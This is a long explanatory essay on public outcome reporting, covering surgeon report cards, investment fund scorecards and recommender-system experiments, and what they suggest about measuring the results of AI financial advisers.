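The death rate among people who have surgery can fall while total deaths rise. Suppose surgeons operate on 400 patients with a 1% risk of dying and 100 with a 10% risk. Of these 500 patients, 4 + 10 = 14 die, or 2.8%. If the surgeons then turn away half of the high-risk group, 4 + 5 = 9 of their 450 patients die, or 2.0%. But the 50 patients they turn away have a 20% risk of dying without surgery, so 10 of them also die, and total deaths rise from 14 to 19.

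Accurate risk adjustment would remove the reward for this, because the expected number of deaths would also drop from 14 to 9. On average, surgeons would then gain only by refusing patients who are sicker than their records show. They can often recognise these patients because, unlike the state's analysts, they have examined them. Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, add that a cautious surgeon might refuse risky patients even if the adjustment were right on average, because a run of bad luck can damage a reputation more than a run of good luck improves it.

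Surgeons' own accounts conflict. In a survey that Dranove and colleagues cite, 63% of heart surgeons said that report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates for bypasses. Yet 70% of the New York heart surgeons who answered an anonymous survey in 1997 reported no change in their practice.

Peterson and colleagues found no sign that New Yorkers were losing access to bypass surgery. Among elderly residents who had a bypass, the share who went to another state for it fell from 12.5% to 11.3%, and elderly heart attack patients became more likely to have the operation.

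Dranove and colleagues reached a much less favourable conclusion with data from the same insurance programme. They studied about 1.77 million elderly Americans admitted to hospital with heart attacks between 1987 and 1994, whether or not they had surgery. Because a heart attack is an emergency, surgeons have little influence over who is admitted with one. The researchers used difference-in-differences to compare changes in New York and Pennsylvania, which both published surgeons' results, with changes in other states.

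They found that report cards raised the share of heart attack patients who had a bypass within a year by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points, from a base of about 13%. All of the increase was among healthier patients. Among sicker patients, meaning those who had been in hospital during the previous year, the bypass rate did not rise, and the share who had an angioplasty, in which a doctor widens the blocked artery from inside, fell by 1.5 to 1.7 points. The share readmitted with heart failure rose by about 2.1 points among sicker patients and fell by 0.2 points among healthier ones. Hospital spending rose by about 4%. Deaths within a year rose by an estimated 0.45 points from a base of 33%, an increase that could easily be due to chance.

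The two studies differ mainly in which patients they counted. When Dranove and colleagues applied their method only to people who had bypasses, the share who died within a year appeared to fall by about one point, similar to the improvement Peterson and colleagues had found. The apparent benefit disappeared when they counted all heart attack patients. The studies also cover different periods. Peterson's data end in 1992, when New York had just begun naming surgeons and before Pennsylvania's reports could have had much effect.

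Peterson found that bypasses became more common after heart attacks, which is compatible with Dranove's findings because an overall increase can hide a failure to treat sicker patients. Dranove's study is therefore the better test of avoidance. But only two states had these report cards, so any other change in their heart care would look like an effect of publication. The harm to sicker patients also seems large relative to the change in treatment. Even if missing an angioplasty had caused every such patient to be readmitted with heart failure, that would not explain the whole 2.1-point rise. Dranove and colleagues suggest that delays and other changes in care, which they could not observe, contributed.

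The study also found that sicker heart attack patients increasingly went to teaching hospitals, which may have been better equipped to treat them. It covered at most four years, which was too short to see whether weaker surgeons would leave and others improve.

Dranove and colleagues advised reporting on everyone with an illness instead of everyone who has a particular operation, so that a hospital can't improve its figures by withholding the operation from sicker patients. California and Wisconsin did this, and the researchers found no robust evidence that surgery there shifted towards healthier patients. This is weak support for the design, because those reports used less detailed data and California's began only in 1994.

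New York's narrower remedy, since 2006, has been to leave out patients in cardiogenic shock, whose failing hearts cause dangerously low blood pressure. They made up 610 cases, or 1% of heart operations, between 2013 and 2015. Leivaditis and colleagues report that excluding such patients has reduced avoidance, but that some high-risk groups may still go without treatment. The drawback is that people can't use the public figures to judge how well hospitals treat the patients most likely to die.

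### When patients look sicker on paper

A hospital can also improve its risk-adjusted rate by recording more risk factors. In Hannan's data, the actual death rate fell by only 21%, from 3.52% to 2.78%. The expected rate rose from 2.62% to 3.54%, which accounts for more than half of the 41% fall in the risk-adjusted rate. Surgeons deserve credit for saving sicker patients if that is why the expected rate rose. But it may have risen only because hospitals recorded risk factors more thoroughly, in which case much of the improvement did not reflect better care.

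Jesse Green and Neil Wintfeld raised this problem in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1995. They reported that several risk factors were recorded much more often soon after the programme began. The share of patients recorded as having chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a lung condition, more than doubled within two years.

Dranove and colleagues measured illness using the cost of each patient's hospital care in the year before admission, which is harder to inflate. Among elderly bypass patients in New York and Pennsylvania, this cost fell by 7%, from $4,850 in 1990 to $4,511 in 1994, while in other states it hardly changed. Past spending is a crude measure of health, and the years don't match Hannan's exactly. But there is no sign in these figures that surgeons were taking on sicker patients, so changes in record-keeping probably explain much of the rise in recorded risk.

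Hospitals weren't necessarily lying. Nearly half of the surgeons who answered the 1997 survey picked the wrong definition of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, so some of the early data must have been poor. Records can also become less comparable as they become more complete. *Improving documentation and coding for acute organ dysfunction biases estimates* compared American hospitals' diagnosis codes with laboratory results over nine years. Hospitals became better at recording kidney failure, but the typical patient with that code had a milder case than before. Anyone relying on the codes would have thought patients were getting sicker.

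The same difficulty affected Medicare's Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program, which since 2012 has cut payments to hospitals where too many patients return within 30 days. Christopher Ody and colleagues argued in 2019 that officials had overstated its success. Around the time the programme was announced, a change in electronic billing had let hospitals list more diagnoses for each patient. Patients therefore looked sicker, which raised expected readmissions and lowered risk-adjusted rates without any change in care.

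Recoding doesn't always explain an improvement. English hospital trusts receive an alert when their death rates are unusually high. *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system* reports that most of the trusts examined changed some of their data after an alert. These changes raised the trusts' relative risk of death by 1% to 5%, so they could not explain the falls that followed the alerts.

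### Who used the results?

Ashish Jha and Arnold Epstein studied the New York data from 1989 to 2002 and found that neither good nor bad ratings changed hospitals' market share, according to MDedge, although supporters of the reports had expected patients to choose better surgeons. Surgeons with poor ratings were more likely to retire or stop practising, which could have improved care even if no patient read a report. *Influence of cardiac surgeon report cards on patient referral* found that in 2011, after some 20 years of publication, almost all of New York's cardiologists, who refer patients for surgery, knew about the surgeons' report cards, but few used them or discussed them with patients.

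Low use extends beyond heart surgery. In *Digital Public Reporting Systems for Evaluating Health Care Quality*, Du, Suomi and Damalie (2026) start from the premise that adoption of public reporting systems in health care remains low, and suggest that a mismatch between the information and users' needs can explain this.

Hospitals can learn from their results without publishing them. In northern New England, five hospitals pooled their bypass surgery data and shared the results among themselves. Relias Media's *Cutting bypass variation, collaborative saves lives* describes how surgeons at first blamed the differences in death rates on sicker patients. After seeing the shared data, they accepted that the differences were real, compared how each hospital cared for its patients, and began making changes. The US Cystic Fibrosis Foundation's registry similarly showed clinics how their patients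 fared compared with others for decades before the foundation made clinics' results public in 2006.

Deaths after bypass surgery also fell in northern New England, which used private feedback, so such feedback may achieve much of what publication does while tempting surgeons less to refuse hard cases. But deaths fell in Massachusetts too, which had neither programme, so the comparison can't establish this.

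Metcalfe, Rios Diaz and colleagues (2018) reviewed the wider evidence in *Impact of public release of performance data* and judged it "inadequate to directly inform policy and practice". Leivaditis and colleagues are more positive and see modest but meaningful improvements in heart surgery, but their narrative review did not formally assess the risk of bias in the underlying studies.

Another weakness of voluntary reporting is that the hospitals that take part may already be better than the rest. Mullen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Public Reporting of Quality and Clinical Outcomes*, studied 2,423 American hospitals that could choose whether to publish how well they followed guidelines for treating strokes. About 65% did so, and participation more than doubled after the magazine *US News & World Report* promised credit for it in its hospital rankings. Patients at the hospitals that published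 more often received all the recommended care (95.2% against 92.3%), but were about equally likely to die in hospital. Even the difference in care may have little to do with publication, because 76% of the hospitals that published had won an award for stroke care before the reporting programme began, compared with 38% of the others.

### Which features would work for AI advisers?

Several parts of the New York system would transfer easily to AI advisers. Publishers could agree on what counts as a serious debt problem, and an outside auditor could check the severity a firm recorded against a sample of its conversations. The auditor could take outcomes from records the firm doesn't control, such as credit files, just as New York uses death records. Firms could use the results to find and correct faults, as the New England surgeons did.

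AI firms would be tempted to avoid hard cases too. An AI adviser can turn someone away by telling her to see a professional. This is often good advice, but a firm whose users' debt figures were published would have a reason to make its assistant give it more often. Following Dranove's suggestion, a publisher could track everyone in an area who misses a card payment and ask which adviser, if any, each of them used. More easily, it could count users from their first question about the problem, including those whom the assistant refers elsewhere. It could also report users in a crisis separately, so that firms would not be punished for helping them and the public could still see how they fared.

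Other features of surgical reporting are harder to reproduce. The 30 days are counted from the date of the bypass, but advice may have no single date to count from. The woman with two credit cards might mention her debts in March while asking about a holiday, ask about a loan in June and follow the advice in September. A publisher could count from the first question about missed payments. This is somewhat arbitrary, but it would be fair enough if every firm applied the same rule.

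The lack of a compulsory record is a more serious obstacle. New York can require hospitals to report every bypass operation, and the hospitals know who their patients are. A regulator could likewise require AI firms to report every debt conversation, but it couldn't make users give their names, describe their circumstances fully or agree to a search of their credit files. Those who agreed might well be doing better than those who didn't. If firms could also choose whether to take part, the stroke programme suggests that the better ones would be the most likely to volunteer.

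If an AI adviser had a million users, luck would move a 1.56% rate by only about 0.02 percentage points. Even tiny differences between large advisers would therefore fall outside the funnel, but selection bias could still account for most of them, so it becomes a more important problem at this scale. A funnel plot would remain useful for small, specialised advisers and for groups of users too small to give a reliable figure.

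After a bad result, each New York hospital had to find and fix its own faults, but an AI firm whose single model serves millions can correct a fault for every user in one update, or introduce a new one just as quickly. Each update also makes it less reasonable to pool several years of results, as New York does for its surgeons.

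## What does fund performance reporting show about telling skill from luck?

Investment funds have published comparable results for decades, but even a long record rarely shows whether a manager is skilled or lucky. Any advantage a manager has is usually small compared with the yearly ups and downs of their returns, so detecting it can take longer than a career. An AI adviser with millions of users would produce far more data, but the data would help less than the number of users suggests, because people who follow the same advice tend to gain or lose together.

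### How funds report their results

An actively managed fund employs someone to choose investments in the hope of beating a market index, such as the S&P 500, which covers about 500 of the largest American companies. Both active funds and index funds report their returns after fees over fixed periods, such as one, five and ten years, alongside the return on a benchmark index.

The best-known scorecard is SPIVA (S&P Indices Versus Active), which S&P Dow Jones Indices has published since 2002. Edwards explains the method in *SPIVA By the Numbers*. The company's analysts list every active fund on sale at the start of a period, then count how many still exist at the end and have beaten the benchmark for their category. They count every other fund as an underperformer, including those that closed or merged.

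The latest edition, *SPIVA U.S. Mid-Year 2026* (Ganti, Flaherty and Didio, 2026), reports that 67% of funds investing in large American companies trailed the S&P 500 in the first half of 2026, down from 79% in 2025. The share is generally higher over longer periods. The 15-year figure below comes from *The Data on Active Large Cap Underperformance* (2025) and the 20-year figure from *Active Management's Persistent Failure* (Swedroe).

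| Period | Type of US share fund | Funds that trailed their benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2026 | Large companies | 67% |
| 2025 | Large companies | 79% |
| 2025 | All | 80% |
| 10 years to end of 2025 | All | 90% |
| 15 years to end of 2024 | Large companies | 89.5% |
| 20 years to end of 2025 | All | 95.0% |

S&P has a stake in these results because it earns money from index funds that license its indices. Its comparison is also slightly unfair to active funds, because an index has no running costs. The research firm Morningstar uses a more realistic baseline, the average return of comparable index funds. In the year to June 2026, 38% of active US share funds survived and beat that baseline, which is a minority but a larger share than in S&P's figures.

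Fees explain part of the shortfall. Ganti, Di Gioia and Flaherty, in *SPIVA Institutional Scorecard*, found that 87% of share funds trailed their benchmarks over ten years after fees, and 71% before fees. Both figures count funds that closed as failures, whatever their returns, so 71% is not the share of managers who chose badly.

The results also depend on whether the analyst weights funds equally or by size. Swedroe reports that over 20 years the average US share fund trailed its benchmark by 2.59 percentage points a year. Weighting by size reduces the shortfall to 1.47 points. An average across AI advisers would have the same problem if it gave an app with 500 users as much weight as ChatGPT.

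### How long skill takes to show

Suppose a manager beats the index by an average of $x$ percentage points a year, and this excess return has a volatility (standard deviation) of $\sigma$ points from year to year. If the years are independent, the average over $T$ years has a standard error of $\sigma/\sqrt{T}$. Dividing the average by its standard error gives the $t$-statistic:

$$t=\frac{x}{\sigma/\sqrt{T}}=\frac{x\sqrt{T}}{\sigma}.$$

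Researchers usually want a $t$ of about 2 before they call a result statistically significant. With an excess return of 1% and a volatility of 5%,

$$2=\frac{1\times\sqrt{T}}{5}\quad\Rightarrow\quad T=100\text{ years}.$$

Even then, a manager who really is that good has only about an even chance of reaching 2, because luck can lower the measured average as well as raise it. An 80% chance would take about 196 years. Yet a 1% advantage is well worth having, since it would add roughly £2,000 to a £10,000 investment over 20 years even if the index did not grow.

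Checking the results every month doesn't help. This gives twelve times as many observations, but each one contains a twelfth of the excess return and is much noisier relative to that return, and these effects cancel exactly. Large differences show up sooner. An excess return of 5% would take four years to reach a $t$ of 2, as would a shortfall of the same size, so a report could show that an adviser is terrible long before it could show that one is fairly good.

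Fees can be compared without waiting years for results. If one fund charges 1% a year more than another, its investors lose that 1% every year, and anyone can see the charge in the price list. An outcome report on AI investment advice could therefore show within months whether users had moved to cheaper funds, but it might need decades to show whether they had picked better shares.

### Last year's winners

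If some managers are skilled, funds that do well in one period should tend to do well in the next. In *U.S. Persistence Scorecard*, Ganti, Di Gioia and colleagues followed 334 large-company funds that were in the top half of their category in 2021. Only 15 of them (4.5%) stayed in the top half in each of the next four years. If every fund had a 50% chance each year, about 21 would have ($0.5^4$, or 6.25%).

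S&P presents this as evidence that success is mostly luck, but the results look different from another starting year. Of the large-company funds in the top half in 2023, 49% stayed there for the next two years, about twice the 25% expected by chance. This is probably because the same kinds of shares led the market in all three years. The rankings change when other kinds of shares take the lead. Among large-company funds in the bottom quarter for the three years to 2022, 49% were in the top quarter for the next three, while only 6% of the top-quarter funds stayed there.

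Mark Carhart's *On Persistence in Mutual Fund Performance* (1997) remains the classic study of this pattern. Carhart ranked American share funds by their previous year's return, using data from 1962 to 1993 that included funds which had since closed. The top tenth went on to beat the bottom tenth by about 8 percentage points a year, but most of this gap had explanations other than skill. About 4.6 points came from the size of the companies the funds held and from momentum, the tendency of shares that have recently risen to keep rising for a while. Another 1.7 points came from differences in fees and trading costs. The main persistence left unexplained was among the worst funds, which kept doing badly.

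A manager who happens to hold last year's winning shares will therefore often do well again without any special insight. Anyone could copy this approach cheaply, so a portfolio of similar shares is a fairer baseline than the whole market.

In *Luck versus Skill in the Cross-Section of Mutual Fund Returns* (2010), Eugene Fama and Kenneth French asked how many funds would have outstanding results by luck alone. Among 3,000 funds with no skill, about 70 would have a $t$-statistic above 2 by luck, so a $t$ above 2 is weak evidence of skill in a fund picked as the best of thousands.

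They first estimated each fund's alpha, the part of its return that its exposure to the market and to particular kinds of shares doesn't explain. They then subtracted that alpha from the fund's returns to simulate an industry in which every manager had just enough skill to cover costs. They drew a set of months at random from these adjusted returns 10,000 times to see how good the best funds would look through luck alone. Each draw used the same months for every fund, so funds that had risen and fallen together in reality still did so in the simulation.

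After costs, most of the real funds did worse than their simulated counterparts, and only the very top funds showed any sign of skill. As a group, active funds trailed by about 1% a year, roughly what they cost to run. When Fama and French looked at returns before costs, they found signs of real skill at the top and real incompetence at the bottom. So some managers probably are skilled, but investors have no reliable way to pick them out, and costs absorb most of the benefit.

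### Counting the failures

Funds with poor records are more likely to close, so an average of the funds that still exist overstates how well funds have done, an error called survivorship bias. In *Survivorship Bias and Mutual Fund Performance* (1996), Edwin Elton, Martin Gruber and Christopher Blake tracked every American share fund that existed at the end of 1976, including those that later merged. They estimated that leaving out the funds that disappeared raised the average return by about 0.9 percentage points a year, nearly as much as the whole shortfall that Fama and French found.

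Counting only surviving funds inflates the share of winners. In the 20-year SPIVA figures, 47.3% of the original funds survived and 5.0% beat the benchmark. Someone who looked only at the survivors would find that 10.6% (5.0/47.3) had succeeded, more than twice the true share. Ganti (2026) notes in *Measuring the Managers* that among general large-company funds, most of the "underperformers" over 20 years had not survived, while most of those over one year had survived but trailed the benchmark.

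Fund companies can also hide failures before the public sees them. In incubation, a company starts several funds privately, then opens the successful ones to investors along with their early records. Richard Evans found in *Mutual Fund Incubation* (2010) that incubated funds beat other funds by 3.5 percentage points a year, after adjusting for risk, during the private period. The advantage disappeared once the funds opened to the public.

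An AI firm could easily do the same thing without meaning to deceive anyone. Suppose it tries 20 versions of a budgeting adviser on separate groups of users. All 20 are equally good, but the estimate of each version's effect on savings has a standard error of 2 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the best-looking version will appear, on average, about 3.7 points better than it is. If the firm releases that version and publishes its result, new users will get none of the extra 3.7 points. Measuring the chosen version again on people who weren't in the first test would remove the exaggeration.

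The investment industry's main answer to selective reporting is the Global Investment Performance Standards (GIPS), a voluntary code maintained by CFA Institute, a professional body for investment analysts. A firm that claims to comply must group accounts with the same strategy into "composites" and report each composite's results. It must include every fee-paying account it manages at its own discretion in at least one composite, and keep closed accounts in the historical record for the time it managed them. It must also comply as a whole, so it can't apply the standards only to its best products.

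This prevents a firm from advertising one successful client and ignoring the rest. It is less effective against incubation, because a firm that tests a strategy with its own money may charge no fee, and GIPS does not require firms to include accounts that pay no fee. A similar rule for AI advisers would have to define eligibility differently, since many people use AI without paying. It could cover every version of an adviser that a firm offers to real users, including those the firm later withdraws.

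### The fund's return and the investor's return

A fund's published return is what an investor would have earned by putting in a lump sum at the start and leaving it alone. Suppose a fund gains 20% in its first year and loses 10% in its second. Its return is 8% in total, or 3.9% a year. But an investor who put in £1,000 at the start and another £9,000 after the first year has paid in £10,000 and ends with £9,180. Her money-weighted return, which accounts for when she invested each pound, is about −7.5% a year.

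Morningstar publishes an annual estimate of this difference for the United States. In *Mind the Gap 2026*, Ptak (2026) calculates that funds returned 9.9% a year over the ten years to the end of 2025, while the average dollar invested in them earned 8.7%. The gap of 1.2 percentage points is about 12% of the funds' return.

Ptak warns against reading this gap as the cost of buying high and selling low, as many people do. Someone who invests part of every pay cheque will have most of her money in the fund during the later years, so her return will differ from the fund's even if she never tries to time the market. The gap was also only 0.4 points for US share funds, the largest group, so some of the overall gap probably comes from money moving into funds with lower returns, such as bond funds. That move may be sensible for someone close to retirement.

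Fulkerson, Jordan and colleagues (2026), in *Bad Timing Does Not Cost Investors 15% of Their Funds' Returns*, re-examined the previous year's edition, which also reported a gap of 1.2 points. Using the same sample, they found that poor timing cost investors only 0.10% a year. Both sides agree that a fund's return differs from what its investors earned, but they disagree about how much of the difference is due to investors' poor timing.

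An AI model's score on test questions is like the fund's return, because it shows what happens when somebody uses the system in a standard way. Bean and colleagues found a gap of this kind in medicine, where models given the full scenario did far better than the people who used them. In finance, the gap can begin with what users tell the AI. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes simulations in which people with low financial literacy told the AI less about their finances, got less personal advice, and were nearly $50,000 poorer by age 60 after following it. Real users may also follow only half of the advice, or sell everything the first time the market falls.

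The disagreement over Morningstar's figures is a warning to anyone who publishes such a gap for an AI adviser. If the adviser's users do worse than its test scores suggest, they may have misunderstood its answers, or they may have had good reasons not to follow them.

### Would a million users settle the question?

Users' results from investment advice are often linked, so even an AI adviser with a million users can have the trouble with luck that New York's small hospitals had. Having many users would avoid that trouble only if one user's result had nothing to do with another's.

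Averaging over more users cancels the luck that is particular to each of them, but not the luck they share by following the same advice. Let $s$ be the standard deviation of users' results and $r$ the correlation between any two of them. The variance of the average of $N$ users has a contribution of $s^2$ from each user and $rs^2$ from each of the $N(N-1)$ ordered pairs:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar Y)=\frac{Ns^2+N(N-1)rs^2}{N^2}=s^2\left(r+\frac{1-r}{N}\right).$$

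As $N$ grows, the second term in the brackets shrinks toward zero but the first stays the same. If $s$ is 10 percentage points and $r$ is 0.05, the standard error cannot fall below $10\sqrt{0.05}$, or about 2.2 points.

| Users | Standard error, $r=0$ | Standard error, $r=0.001$ | Standard error, $r=0.05$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.00 | 1.05 | 2.44 |
| 10,000 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 2.24 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 2.24 |

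If users' outcomes have a correlation of 0.05, data from a million users give no more information about the adviser's average effect than data from 20 independent users would ($1/r$). Nobody would notice a correlation that weak by comparing a few users.

If the shared luck is independent from one year to the next, more years of data will average it out, although more users won't. An adviser that really makes its users 1 point a year better off will then reach a $t$ of 2 after $(2\times2.24/1)^2$, or about 20 years. That is much less than the 100 years for a single fund, but no AI model stays on the market for anything like 20 years.

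A comparison group removes some of the shared luck. A stock market crash hurts users and non-users alike, so most of its effect cancels out when the publisher subtracts one group's result from the other's. The correlation that remains between users' results comes mainly from the advice itself. Suppose an assistant tells 100,000 homeowners to fix their mortgage rate for five years. Whether they end up better off than the comparison group depends largely on what interest rates do next, which happens only once. Random assignment doesn't solve this, because everyone assigned to the assistant makes the same bet.

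The harm from a consistent mistake, by contrast, is part of the adviser's true effect, and a large sample will measure it accurately. For example, if the assistant always gets a rule about repossession wrong, its users will lose homes they could have kept. The formula is a problem only when the same advice could have turned out well or badly for everyone together. The correlation is therefore likely to be higher for investments and mortgages than for sore throats, where one patient's recovery depends little on another's.

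A publisher with a single year of results from one adviser can't measure this correlation, because shared good luck raises everybody's result and looks like good advice. The usual confidence interval would treat the million users as independent and give a margin of about 0.02 points either way, when the real uncertainty in this example is more than 4 points. To estimate the effect of shared luck, the publisher needs results from several periods, preferably ones in which markets behaved differently. Human advisers can share mistakes too, as the Canadian ones did, but they are less likely to give thousands of clients the same list of shares on the same day.

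### A daily record of AI stock picks

In *AI Managed Household Portfolios* (2026), Carlin, Israelsen and Wazzan tested whether language models can pick shares. Since August 2025 they have recorded the models' recommendations every day and tracked how the shares did afterwards. Recording the recommendations in advance matters because a model asked about 2023 may have been trained on data showing which shares went up. It also means the failures can't be dropped later.

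According to the research library Altiorem's summary of *AI managed household portfolios*, researchers asked versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok for a portfolio that would beat a market index over one year. Over six months, the recommended shares beat the S&P 500 by a statistically significant 1.7 percentage points. When the researchers compared each share with shares in companies of similar size, with a similar price relative to their assets and similar recent returns, the advantage fell to 0.6 points and was no longer significant. As with Carhart's winning funds, much of the success came from holding the kinds of shares that were doing well anyway.

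The models also chose high-risk portfolios. Without instructions to limit risk, the portfolios had an average beta of 1.6, meaning they tended to move 1.6% for every 1% move in the market. Such portfolios usually beat the index when the market rises and fall further than the index when it drops.

This doesn't prove that the models lack skill. An advantage of 0.6 points in six months is about 1.3% a year, and if its annual volatility were 10%, it would take well over 200 years to reach a $t$ of 2. Recording recommendations daily helps only a little, because each day's portfolio holds much the same shares as the previous day's. The calculations allowed for this overlap, but the data still cover only one favourable market. The models used at the start are also already out of date.

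The risk of shared losses is easier to see. Semiconductor companies made up about 41% of the portfolios on average, and Gemini typically chose only four or five shares. ThinkAdvisor's *Chatbots Chase Headlines When Picking Stocks, Research Finds* (2026) reports that one version of ChatGPT kept 18% to 20% of the money in the chipmaker Nvidia. If Nvidia's price halved, everyone who had followed that advice would lose 9% to 10% of their investment at once. The models seemed to choose shares mainly by the companies' media attention, so people who used different chatbots could easily end up owning the same shares.

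These results come from portfolios the models chose, and nobody invested savings in them. The wording of the request also affected the results, since asking for shares that will beat the market makes a risky list more likely. When Choukhmane's team had ordinary people write their own requests, the advice generally led to more diversified investments, and the investors in Baldinger's study moved towards index funds. The harm the concentrated portfolios could do depends on how many people ask a chatbot for shares that will beat the market and then buy what it suggests.

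## What have experiments on recommender systems shown about users' interests?

Recommender systems choose which posts, videos or products people see, and in what order. Experiments on these systems and on search engine rankings have shown that people can use a product more because it serves them worse. People who gave up Facebook or Instagram for a few weeks felt slightly better on average. The companies that run most of these experiments can measure cause and effect far more reliably than a surgical registry, but they usually measure clicks, visits and revenue, which don't show whether users are better off.

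### How companies test a change

In an A/B test, a company randomly gives users different versions of a product. After a fixed period, often a week or two, it compares the groups on a metric it chose beforehand. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes how Microsoft tested six designs for a home-search box on its property site. Microsoft earned a fee when visitors clicked through to partner sites, so the metric was revenue per user. The best design raised revenue per user by almost 10%.

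An A/B test is a randomized trial, so a platform can directly measure how similar people fare under the alternative, which New York's analysts can only estimate. Testing is also a useful check on expert judgement, since only about a third of the ideas Microsoft tested improved the metric they were meant to improve, and their designers had presumably found the rest just as convincing.

Random assignment doesn't protect a test from faulty records, however. In another Microsoft experiment, engineers added code that ran whenever someone clicked on a search result. The code slowed the page slightly, yet the number of recorded clicks rose. The delay gave browsers more time to report each click before moving to the next page, so Microsoft was probably recording a larger share of clicks rather than receiving more of them. This resembles what happened in New York when hospitals began to record risk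 factors more thoroughly.

### The Bing bug

A more serious problem is that a metric can improve when the service gets worse. During one experiment, a bug made Microsoft's search engine, Bing, show some users very poor results. Queries per user rose by more than 10%, and revenue per user rose by more than 30%. Kohavi and colleagues explain that people who couldn't find what they wanted had to search again, and they clicked on more ads because the ads now looked better than the results.

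Bing's executives were aiming for a larger share of all searches and more revenue per search, so by their own long-term goals the bug looked like a triumph. To find a better metric, the researchers split the number of queries into three parts:

$$\frac{\text{queries}}{\text{month}}=\frac{\text{users}}{\text{month}}\times\frac{\text{sessions}}{\text{user}}\times\frac{\text{queries}}{\text{session}}.$$

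A session is a burst of searching that ends after 30 minutes of inactivity. The number of users can't be used to judge an A/B test, because the company decides how many users go into each group. Queries per session is ambiguous, because more queries may mean that people are struggling and fewer may mean that they have given up. That leaves sessions per user, which should rise if people are satisfied enough to come back.

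Suppose a typical person has 10 sessions a month with 2 queries in each, or 20 queries in total. If worse results raise this to 2.3 queries per session but reduce sessions to 9.6 a month, the total still rises to about 22. Queries have risen by 10% even though sessions have fallen by 4%, and the fall in sessions better predicts what will happen to the business.

Bing made sessions per user a key measure for judging its experiments. That works for a search engine because people always have something else to look up. It would work badly for a debt adviser, because a user who gets good advice and clears her debts has no reason to come back, while one who is left confused and frightened may return every night.

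### What people click on and what they say they want

Social media companies mostly rank posts by predicted engagement, such as the chance that a user will like, reply to or linger over a post. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested whether this ranking gives people what they say they want. In February 2023, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each of 806 users, and the ten most recent tweets from accounts that user followed. Participants rated the tweets in random order, without being told which set each came from, and said whether they wanted to see more like them.

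Overall, people rated the tweets Twitter picked slightly higher than those in the chronological set, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they rated its political picks 0.18 standard deviations lower than the chronological set's political tweets, and the political picks also made them angrier. Twitter's own A/B tests had shown that its ranking kept people on the platform longer than a chronological feed did. Measuring time spent therefore made the ranking look better for users than their own ratings did.

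The researchers also tried ranking the same tweets by what people said they wanted. This reduced anger and hostility, but mainly by removing tweets from the reader's political opponents. The resulting feed would have been more pleasant and perhaps narrower. The study can't show whether it would have served readers better, because it recorded their reactions to about 20 tweets at one moment and didn't measure how they fared afterwards.

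A later study suggests why people's engagement can fail to reflect what they want. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, asked 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) about their values, such as caring for others or respecting tradition, and looked for the same values in posts. Users' values correlated positively with those in posts from accounts they followed (0.30 on average), but slightly negatively with the values that X's ranking promoted (−0.15). People mostly liked and reposted posts that fitted their values. The posts they replied to fitted much less well, probably because people often reply to argue. X's published code gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like.

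The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is limited to 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people, and Epstein and colleagues say it still needs a causal test. When they repeated the study, the ranking was slightly in line with Republicans' values and against only Democrats'. A firm that judged its AI adviser by conversation length could still make the same kind of mistake, since someone who keeps correcting bad advice also writes a lot.

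### Effects that take months to appear

Even a sensible metric can mislead if the test is too short. A search engine that shows more ads will usually earn more that week, but people who keep seeing poor ads may learn to ignore them. Google's researchers call this "ads blindness", and *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) explains how they measured it.

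Running an ordinary A/B test for longer was not enough. The extra ads immediately affect clicks, and this effect varies with the season and with other changes to the site. That variation can easily hide the slower change in people's habits. The researchers solved this problem in two ways.

In the first design, one group saw the changed ads for about three months while another saw the usual ones. Google then showed both groups the same ads, so any remaining difference in how often they clicked had to come from what they had learned during those three months.

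The first design gives no results until the three months are over. The second design therefore added people who saw the changed ads for only one day, with a new random selection every day. On any given day, these newcomers and the long-term group saw the same ads, but only the long-term group had been seeing the changed ads before then, so the difference in their clicking showed how far habits had shifted by that day.

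People's willingness to click on ads changed gradually and then settled at a new level. According to the team's paper, *Focus on the Long-Term* (2015), it rose if the ads people had already seen or clicked on were good, and fell if those ads were bad. An ad's quality included the quality of the page it linked to.

An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose extra ads raise revenue by 10% at first, but people eventually become 12% less likely to click, and half of that change happens in the first 30 days. Revenue after $t$ days, relative to the usual level, is then

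$$1.10\times\left[1-0.12\left(1-2^{-t/30}\right)\right].$$

After two weeks, the company is still earning 6.4% more than usual and would probably keep the extra ads. After three months, it is earning about 1.5% less, and the loss eventually grows to 3.2%.

Google found strong effects of this kind on smartphones and cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues report that the cut was good for both users and the business. Three-month studies were too slow and expensive to run for every change, so the researchers also built a model to predict the long-term effect from short-term measurements, which served as a surrogate outcome.

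Google had a financial reason to find this harm, since annoyed users stopped clicking, but a firm that offers an AI adviser may not. Someone who takes out the wrong loan on an assistant's advice may never connect it with her later difficulties, and may happily go on using the assistant. A long test would reveal the harm only if the firm measured her debts as well as her behaviour in the app.

### Giving up the whole product

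Testing one version of a product against another can't show whether people would be better off without the product. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues studied this question by paying people to leave Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. They asked 2,743 users how much money they would need to deactivate their accounts, then randomly chose some to do so and verified that they had.

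People who left Facebook spent more time with family and friends and more time watching television alone. They knew less about the news and were less politically polarized. Their reported well-being rose by 0.09 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. The improvement was small, but it came from giving up a product that people had wanted to be paid to leave. When the experiment ended, they used Facebook much less than before and put a lower value on it. Allcott and colleagues conclude that the usual way of valuing such products, by how much money people would accept to go without them, may overstate their benefit.

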